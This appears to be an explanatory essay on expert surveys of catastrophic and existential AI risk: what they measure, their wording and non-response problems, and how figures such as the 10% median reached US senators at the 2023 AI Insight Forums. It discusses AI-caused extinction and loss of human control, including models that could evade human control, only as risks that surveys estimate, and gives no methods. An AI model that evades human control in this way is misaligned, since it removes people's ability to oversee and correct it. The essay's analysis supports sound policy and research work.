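# Do expert surveys of catastrophic AI risk change policymakers' views, and how can they be made usable for policy?

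## What the estimates are and what it means for them to influence policy

In expert surveys of catastrophic AI risk, people who study or build artificial intelligence estimate how likely the technology is to kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future. AI Impacts, a research group, has run one series of these surveys since 2016. In the fourth round, published in September 2026, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio.

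A legislator who reads that figure in the week before her committee votes on an AI bill could quote it in the debate, ask her staff for a proper study, change her vote, or do nothing. A 10% chance of losing the human future seems to warrant some response, but the figure alone doesn't determine which one. Before asking whether such estimates change policy, it helps to know what they measure and what would count as a change.

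### What the numbers measure

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, so an estimate of it means little without a definition of how large. In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a study that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, set a far higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

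Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. AI Impacts asks about both outcomes together, as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she wanted to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. If a respondent answers 10%, nobody can therefore tell how much of that is for literal extinction, though Grace sees some evidence that the share is low.

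This matters for policy because the two outcomes may have different causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not entail extinction, because people live all over the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. A process that wrecked global institutions would need another mechanism to kill the survivors. A legislator thinking of engineered viruses and one thinking of a slow transfer of power to machines might both accept the 10% estimate but want quite different laws.

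A survey yields hundreds or thousands of answers, which analysts have to summarize. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 19.2%. If the highest answer rises from 60% to 100%, the mean rises to 27.2% but the median stays at 10%.

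Real answers are lopsided in this way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in 2023 the general version of the AI Impacts question drew a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Someone can honestly quote the mean to sound alarming or the median to sound calmer, but neither shows how much the researchers disagree. In the round behind the 10% figure, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

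People in the field also state their p(doom), an informal name for one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often without a date or a definition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three such statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These numbers can't be used to rank the three people by how worried they are, because the periods and assumptions differ. Williams gave a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that holds only under a stated assumption, so it would no longer apply if a government passed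 a serious AI law.

Details like these get lost easily. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary points at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) change this to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier, and attribute the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers rather than to Hubinger alone.

### Where the numbers come from

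In an expert survey, the organisers send a questionnaire to many specialists and summarise their answers without any discussion among the respondents. The results give some idea of what the whole field thinks, rather than just its most quoted members, but they do not show whether the respondents are good at forecasting.

Forecasting panels try to address that. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific, quantified predictions about AI and then measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Such panels often include superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Scoring works well for events that happen, or fail to happen, within a few years. It cannot work for extinction, so legislators have to rely on a panel's record on short-range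 questions instead.

The MIT study instead used the Delphi method. Experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their ratings over three rounds. Either kind of panel can still hide disagreement. According to IDM, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but Kauk notes that superforecasters and subject specialists differ by roughly a factor of ten.

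Individual statements are the easiest estimates to produce and probably the easiest to remember. They carry the authority of the speaker's job, sometimes more than the speaker intends. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving a personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and he later added that the risk from today's models remains low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

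An official can question an individual about his reasons, which she can't do with a median estimate. But the people who speak up are a selected group. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the project's makers recruited through personal contacts and that mostly people with something to say agreed.

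Public polls are different, though their results also come as percentages. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 53% is the share of people who chose those answers, and it can't be converted into a probability that AI will destroy humanity, because "somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another.

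Polls about worry are even further from giving a probability. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI. But a public that put the risk at 2% and found that alarming would report more concern than one that put it at 30% and had decided not to dwell on it. Questions to experts can also measure the share of people who are concerned rather than the probability of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the MIT study asked its panel for their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, which is a share of people. Legislators have good reason to care about polls because they bear on what voters will support, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

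By late 2026 people were citing the 10% figure with several meanings, and one of its sources was a poll of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kauk asked 241 of them the general AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. He thinks their answers probably reflect published expert polls along with the rest of what people have written. An aide who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on the survey may therefore get an answer derived from the survey itself.

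| Reported by | Whose 10% | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Median answer in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated |
| Financial Express | Hubinger's own view ("greater than 10%") | Extinction | Next ten years |
| IDM | A level that 18 of the MIT study's 24 risks exceeded | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable social damage | By 2030 |
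| Kauk | Median output of 241 language models | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated |

The MIT panel judged each of 18 separate risks more than 10% likely. NDTV reported this as a 10% chance that AI systems cause catastrophic harm, but the panel's answers imply a higher overall chance, because any one of the risks is enough for a catastrophe.

### From reading a number to acting on it

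An estimate influences an official when she thinks or does something she would not have thought or done without it. This can happen at several points, and influence at one does not guarantee influence at the next.

Suppose the legislator's aide puts the AI Impacts result into a briefing note. The legislator is exposed to the estimate when she reads the note. To understand it, she has to know that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, with no deadline. If she concludes that one researcher in ten expects humanity to die out, she has misunderstood it. Her belief changes if she revises her own estimate of the risk. She won't revise it if she had already assumed about 10%, or if she thinks AI researchers have no means of knowing.

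Policymakers may cite a survey publicly without having changed their beliefs. A legislator may quote it because she wanted a figure for a speech she had already written. A colleague may be badly frightened by the same survey but say nothing because his party has other priorities. A change of decision means that a vote, an amendment or a budget line comes out differently, and beliefs can shift considerably without changing any decision.

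On a simple reckoning, a law to reduce the risk of a catastrophe is worth passing if *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the fraction of the risk that the law would remove, and *C* is the cost of the law. The survey estimates only *p*. If a legislator has no idea whether the law would work, *r* could be close to zero, and doubling *p* barely helps her decide. If she thinks the law would work and values human survival very highly, even a small *p* is enough to justify it. A commenter on Hanania's post takes this second view, saying that chances of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy.

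*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, similarly argues that decisionmakers have historically underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from an event's probability alone whether a given course of action would change it. It adds that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably decide differently because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ. So a legislator who believes the 10% estimate and votes against the bill hasn't necessarily ignored the evidence.

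"Policymaker" here covers anyone who makes or prepares public decisions, but elected politicians and their staff do different jobs. An adviser or civil servant may read a whole survey report and pass one line of it to the minister, or leave it out of a briefing because it has no bearing on the matter in hand. Much of the exposure and understanding therefore happens among staff, while public citation and the final vote belong mostly to politicians. An estimate can be well known throughout a ministry without the minister ever hearing of it. She may also read it in a newspaper, with no analyst to point out that it has no deadline.

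### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Scholars of government have long argued about what it means to "use" research. Carol Weiss's classic 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings. Later writers usually distinguish three broader kinds of use.

In instrumental use, the kind most people picture, a finding helps settle a pending decision. Using an estimate of AI catastrophe this way would require a rule or argument that links the number to an action. Such rules exist for other hazards. IDM notes that under many risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" and would normally require mitigation. The AI Impacts median is not tied to a five-year period, so an official could not apply that kind of rule to it as it stands.

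Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem without determining a particular decision. Weiss called this enlightenment and thought it was perhaps the most common way social science enters policy. Officials pick up ideas from the press, colleagues and conversation, and later don't remember where they came from. She also warned that findings that spread this way arrive oversimplified or distorted.

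The people who ran the survey seem to have this use in mind. Grace argues that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that the answers show this to be false whether or not they are accurate forecasts. She describes the figures as rough estimates, which often call for urgent and more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because rushing a technology or regulating it carefully is already a bet on the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is deciding.

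Symbolic use means using research to support a position one already holds, as when a legislator adds a study to a finished speech. Weiss considered it legitimate to use research as political ammunition if the user does not distort it and opponents also have access to it. She was more critical of tactical use, in which an agency cites an ongoing study as a reason to delay action. A government could delay action on AI risk in this way by commissioning another survey.

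### What would count as evidence of influence

Hearing transcripts, briefing notes, successive drafts of a bill and the published reasons for a rule are good evidence of what policymakers were exposed to and what they cited. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that deploying models which could evade human control is unacceptable. The record of that session shows what he told members, but it cannot show whether any of them changed their minds. Counting citations can overstate influence, because symbolic use produces many quotations, or understate it, because conceptual use may produce none.

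Drafts are more informative. If a provision first appears after an analyst received a survey, and she cites the survey as the reason in her memo, that is fair evidence that the survey changed the decision. Interviews with the drafters can strengthen this evidence, though people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

To measure changes of belief, a researcher can ask the same officials for their own estimate of the risk before and after a briefing, and test at the same time whether they understood it. But other events in between can also change officials' estimates. AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in the same month that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and Hubinger gave his estimate. If officials had grown more worried that September, a before-and-after comparison could not have separated the survey's effect from that of the other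 news.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of officials a briefing that contains the estimate, and give the rest the same briefing without it. Both groups are exposed to the same news, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the estimate. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a survey estimate of AI catastrophe on policymakers in this way. Even a good one would most likely record what officials say they would support, which may differ from how they vote. Results from parliamentary aides also might not apply to ministers.

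## How surveys produce a probability of catastrophe

AI Impacts bases its estimates on the answers of AI researchers it contacts by email. For the 2023 round, the organisers looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and emailed each person individually. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,607 of the 20,066 emails bounced and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of the working addresses.

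The organisers repeated the exercise in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that they wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. The 10% risk estimate that circulated in autumn 2026 was therefore based on answers from 21 months earlier, before the events of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts' 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents, although AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

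### Whose opinion the survey measures

The sampling frame is the list of people who could receive an invitation. It leaves out people who work on AI policy or build AI products without publishing at these six venues. The organisers think the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. This gap is a problem for officials, since these researchers see the newest systems first. It is hard to say whether the gap raises or lowers the estimate. The companies employ people as worried as Hubinger, and presumably also many who joined because they expect AI to go well.

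Sarma and colleagues raise the related problem that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise the risk estimate rather than lower it, because a researcher who expects very capable machines soon may take the dangers more seriously than a colleague who thinks the field is stuck.

A survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk suggests how much results can depend on who is asked. The median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the self-selected audience as one likely reason. The difference may also reflect slight changes to the wording, the use of ranges instead of an empty box, and the more than two years between the surveys.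 Officials should be as careful about treating the AI Impacts figure as the opinion of "AI experts" in general as they would be about treating the Harvard figure as the opinion of AI researchers.

### What the respondents read

AI Impacts words the extinction question in three ways and gives each respondent one version at random. Nearly everyone also answers a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" will be. The organisers define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the questionnaire gives human extinction as an example of the worst.

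| What the respondent estimates | Who received it in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| The same, within the next hundred years | About a quarter | 5% |
| The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome | About a quarter | 10% |
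| The share of 100% that belongs to "extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | Nearly everyone | 5% |

The survey randomly assigned half the respondents to the general question and the other half to a different version. The 1,321 answers to the general question therefore don't mean that half the respondents skipped it, as critics have sometimes assumed. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts. Random assignment also lets the organisers measure the effect of wording, because any large difference between the groups' answers must come from it.

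When the question named inability to control AI as the cause, the median probability was twice as high as for the broader question about AI advances ending humanity. If the answers were consistent, it would be no higher, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could end humanity. People could also use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, which leads respondents to give it a higher probability.

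The gap between the medians exaggerates how much the answers differed, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents answer differently. IFLScience quotes the organisers as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave the extinction outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. A median of 10% requires at least half of the respondents to answer 10% or more, so the 51.4% must belong to the version about control. The shares for the other two were at most about ten points lower, but that was enough to halve the median. The same article wrongly reports the 5% median as the mean.

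AI researchers probably became more worried between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, but not nearly twice as worried, even though the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2024, 51% of respondents across all three versions of the question gave at least a 10% chance, only slightly more than the equivalent share in 2023.

### The missing deadline

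Because the general question contains no date, a respondent may be thinking of the next twenty years or the next thousand, and the organisers can't tell which. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, the risk in any five-year period is about 0.5%. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the five-year risk is about 5%, and many governments would treat a 5% chance of losing the country within a parliamentary term as an emergency.

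AI Impacts added the hundred-year version partly to check whether a time limit changed the answers, and the median in 2023 was 5% with or without it. The organisers correctly reason that if the chance is 5% within a century, it must be at least that high for all time, so the headline figure is safe as a lower bound. But the matching medians could mean that respondents believe almost all the danger lies in this century, which would be useful for a government to know, or that they react to the word "extinction" and pay little attention to the period. In the second case, a version that said "within ten years" might also have produced 5%. A legislator therefore can't assume that the century estimate can be divided into estimates for shorter periods.

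Other answers in the same survey suggest that researchers' estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half for the year in which it would reach certain probabilities. Both answers describe the same belief, but the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Respondents' combined forecast also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what accounts for this 69-year gap. In the 2024 round, the gap was still 56 years.

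The medians on extinction, 5% and 10%, are fairly close together compared with the forecasts about dates, which counts in their favour. But the three extinction questions are also more alike than the questions about dates, so respondents had less opportunity to contradict themselves.

### The people who did not answer

With 1,321 answers spread as widely as those to the general question, chance alone would shift the mean by only about a percentage point either way. But a large sample doesn't correct for non-response bias, which occurs when the people who reply differ from those who don't. This bias could be large, because 85% of the invited researchers didn't reply in 2023 and about 90% didn't in 2024. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future than those who find the subject silly.

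AI Impacts took several steps to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered $50 for a completed questionnaire and sent many reminders to give people without a strong interest a reason to answer too. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third of these mentioned extinction.

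The organisers also checked for bias in the answers they received. Respondents rated how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the highest level, which AI Impacts uses as a rough ceiling on the share who work on AI safety. The median among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the headline number was not produced by people already very worried about AI.

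This seems to me a convincing answer to the charge that activists inflated the result.

If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median estimate as people who have studied it, expertise on the subject doesn't seem to affect their estimates much.

The test also leaves out the sceptics who never replied. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. Suppose the share is 10%, all of these people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble those who replied. The 2023 median for the whole list would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts had calculated that percentile for another purpose, and it was still 5%.

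The 2024 median is more sensitive to non-response. Since 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, the median for the whole list would drop below 10% if only about two in every hundred invited researchers had not replied because they thought the risk negligible. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, so the median would fall to 1% only if more than a third of non-respondents had stayed away for that reason. An aide could therefore say with some confidence that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at around 5% or 10%, but would be unwise to insist on 10%.

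Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers on the list. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average. Those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the group's low response rate would make the published estimate too low.

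### A tournament instead of a questionnaire

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spend about 15 minutes on the questionnaire and never have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months forecasting the chances of various disasters, including extinction caused by AI before 2100. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the others specialised in particular dangers. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts throughout, somewhat as the experts did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Because nobody could score the long-range forecasts in the usual way, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

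The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The two groups' estimates overlapped, though press accounts tend to reduce them to two camps with two numbers. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster, and another quarter answered 12% or more. Among superforecasters and specialists together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

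The tournament experts' 3% and the survey's 5% are broadly consistent. The tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, while the survey question also included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so the survey figure should be higher. The experts' disagreement with the superforecasters is harder to resolve, because AI experts know more about the technology but superforecasters have the better forecasting record.

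The Institute also asked members of the public about extinction, and their answers depended heavily on the response format. The median was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or roughly 750,000 times lower.

Both formats influence the answers people give. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still type 1 or 5 into a percentage box, because 0.00001 doesn't feel like an answer. Critics of AI Impacts have made this point about its survey, suggesting that a researcher who writes 5% may mean something closer to 0.01%. A list of unlikely events encourages people to choose a number of similar size to those on the list. This is anchoring, in which a number or example people have already seen affects their answer.

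Researchers who work with numbers every day are probably less suggestible than the public, and the tournament offers some evidence of this. A quarter of its AI experts gave answers of 0.25% or less, so specialists do give small numbers when they mean them. But those experts had months to think, while survey respondents have minutes. A future survey could test whether the response format affects researchers' answers, with little extra effort, by asking a random half of them for odds instead of percentages.

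### When nobody mentions extinction

Researchers at University College London, led by Cian O'Donovan, took a different approach and asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes. They wanted to know whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats represents what people in the field think. Some questions let respondents write their own answers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports.

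A minister could easily hear from one adviser that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will lose its future, and from another in the same week that almost none of them name this as their main worry. One of the surveys would seem to be wrong.

AI Impacts thinks the rival survey is weaker because O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4%, against its own 15% in 2023, chose the survey population in a way that outsiders can't check, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. Some of these criticisms are fair, especially the one about transparency. But the comparison now favors AI Impacts less, since its 2024 round had a response rate of 10% and it removed 23% of the replies because they came from people invited by mistake. In any case, a difference in quality is unlikely to explain results so far apart.

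The two teams measured different things. An open question about concerns measures salience, meaning what comes to mind first and seems most pressing. A closed question such as "what probability do you put on this?" measures how likely people think an event is once somebody has raised it. Someone can give different answers to the two without contradiction. For example, a homeowner asked what worries her about her house may mention the damp in the kitchen. Asked for the chance of a serious fire in the next thirty years, she may say 1%, and she probably pays for insurance because of that risk.

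The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a thousand researchers all put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% and the chance of widespread AI-generated disinformation at 95%. If they are surveyed about their main concern, nearly all of them may write "disinformation" and hardly any may mention existential catastrophe, even though they all give it a 10% chance.

AI Impacts' respondents show roughly this pattern. In the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of them also gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment a few questions later. The two surveys therefore broadly agree about which problems researchers find most pressing, but only AI Impacts asked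 how likely the worst one is.

Open-ended questions require someone to sort thousands of written answers into categories, and sorters may disagree about whether an answer like "losing control" or "misuse by bad actors" counts as existential risk. A question that asks for one main concern also leaves out all the others, so extinction would not appear in the results even if it were every researcher's second-greatest worry.

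### Does the wording build in the premise?

The London team also objects that the AI Impacts questions assume what they are supposed to find out. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has made a similar complaint. The argument is that asking how likely AI is to wipe out humanity implies that this is a serious possibility, and respondents will give a number out of politeness.

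Taken literally, the objection applies only to the question with five outcomes. That question asks about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, so respondents have to assume that it exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. Her overall probability of a catastrophe by this route is 3%, but her answer goes into the results as 5%. An official who quotes that figure without the condition overstates her view. The general question asks about "future AI advances" without this condition, so a researcher who thinks they will never amount to much can answer 0%. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers started at 0%, so at least about one respondent in twenty gave that answer.

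A weaker form of the objection is much harder to dismiss. Even a question that permits 0% can make an outcome seem more plausible by mentioning it. AI Impacts says that half its respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire first mentioned extinction, and that it gets similar medians from all four questions. The question with five outcomes is the most useful check because it gives good outcomes as much room as bad ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad" in the first round, in 2016. In 2023, 38% of respondents put the worst outcome at 10% or more, compared with 41.2% to 51.4% on the questions that ask only about extinction or disempowerment. Asking about catastrophe alone may therefore raise that share somewhat, but most of it remains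 when the question also includes good outcomes.

That doesn't fully answer the critics. All four questions mention extinction, so the agreement between their answers doesn't show what researchers would say if nobody had brought it up. The balanced question is also biased, because people who divide 100% among five boxes tend to put something in each, even the one they think least likely. The direct questions about extinction come at the end, after respondents have spent most of the questionnaire thinking about powerful AI and what might go wrong with it.

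Random assignment could test the objection just as it tests the other wording effects. The organisers could ask some respondents for the probability on the first page and others on the last. They could also give a random group the option of answering that the question has no meaningful numerical answer, and count how many choose it. The objection would lose most of its force if 5% chose that option, but if half did, legislators should know that before citing the median in a debate.

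## How survey figures have reached officials

The US Senate's AI Insight Forums are an unusually well-documented case of legislators asking experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. Four senators invited more than 150 experts to the nine forums in autumn 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began it by asking all the participants for their p(doom), the probability they gave to such a catastrophe. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports, citing people in the room, that the answers varied widely and that some participants declined to give one. Schumer would not tell reporters his own number, unlike Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who put hers at 15%.

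He could hardly have learned much about the risk from the answers. Two guests who both said 10% might have had different periods or outcomes in mind. The US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen guests, including AI researchers, a venture capitalist, and the chief executives of a robotics company and a voice-security company. The median answer in such a mixed group depends mostly on whom the senators invited.

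The meeting may still have changed Schumer's view of what experts think, which is also what a survey measures. He said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. But he had just spent a morning listening to them, so their figures may have had little to do with the change.

### What the participants wrote down

The written statements give a better idea of the evidence senators received. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told them that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, went much further in *Written statement*. He called human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making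 AI want what people want. This forecast is conditional, so it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was overall.

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2023) was more guarded in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. He thought there was enough evidence to prepare seriously for very rapid progress, but conceded that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong.

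Other guests thought the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, called such fears "vastly overhyped". Casado (2023), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data". He warned that such predictions could lead to regulation that stifles innovation.

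Bengio, Bourgon, Kaplan, Casado and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all wrote about catastrophe without citing a survey of researchers. The results of the 2023 AI Impacts round did not appear until 2024, but the five could have cited the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents and a median risk estimate of at least 5%. Perhaps those who were worried saw no need to, since the senators had invited them as experts in their own right. A survey would also have been a weak answer to Casado, who was asking for data about AI rather than researchers' opinions of it.

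The proposals at the forum didn't depend on a probability either. Bengio wanted developers to show that potentially catastrophic systems are safe before training and deploying them. Russell (2023) asked for much the same in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, noting that governments already treat nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. Under such a rule, the company has to produce evidence of safety, and the legislature doesn't have to settle on a probability. Bengio also argued that decision-makers should act despite the uncertainty because the consequences could be drastic. In the inequality *r* × *p* × *L* > *C*, he was relying on a very large *L* rather than a particular *p*.

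One guest, Omaar, cited a survey of experts on existential risk scenarios, though not for a probability. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) quoted the survey's observation that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". She represented the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that is generally sceptical of doomsday claims.

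The quoted sentence gives the reason for running the survey, not its result. The survey's organisers had asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which of several scenarios was the most likely cause. The senators could not have learned from the answers how likely a catastrophe was. But the answers might have helped them with prevention, since a legislator who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to know what would cause it.

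Omaar used the quotation to argue that governments should first understand the threats better. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define artificial general intelligence (AGI), test for it and plan a response in case someone built it. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. She also wrote that policymakers can't know whether the worried experts or the dismissive ones are right, so they have to contend with the risk. Grace draws a similar conclusion from the AI Impacts results, but Omaar reached it without using any percentages.

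### From the forum to a policy document

Schumer's prepared remarks contain no survey results. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) mentioned that spring's open letter, in which scientists and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development, and asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points on which he thought everyone could agree. One was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should support it. They probably did not all agree, since attendees told the Washington Examiner (*‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*) that the panel was clearly divided over the extent of the risks.

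Senator Todd Young, one of the four organisers, came closest to asking for what a survey might provide. He told reporters there are many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday", and he wanted a vocabulary and a methodology for measuring different levels of risk. A median of 5% is a point on such a scale, but it wasn't produced by an agreed method of measurement, and a legislator can't use it to tell whether one AI system is more dangerous than another.

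Legislation took longer. Senator Mike Rounds said after the forum that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but wouldn't name them. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer considered comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious". In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees. Its introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought the senators together. Its recommendations include no survey results or probabilities of catastrophe.

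In their roadmap, the senators encouraged committees to define AGI with the help of experts, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to build a policy framework on that analysis. A survey could help estimate the likelihood, since AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. Schumer's question about p(doom) concerns similar things, but the roadmap doesn't connect it to this recommendation. The reason the senators gave was that AGI is very uncertain and people disagree about what it means.

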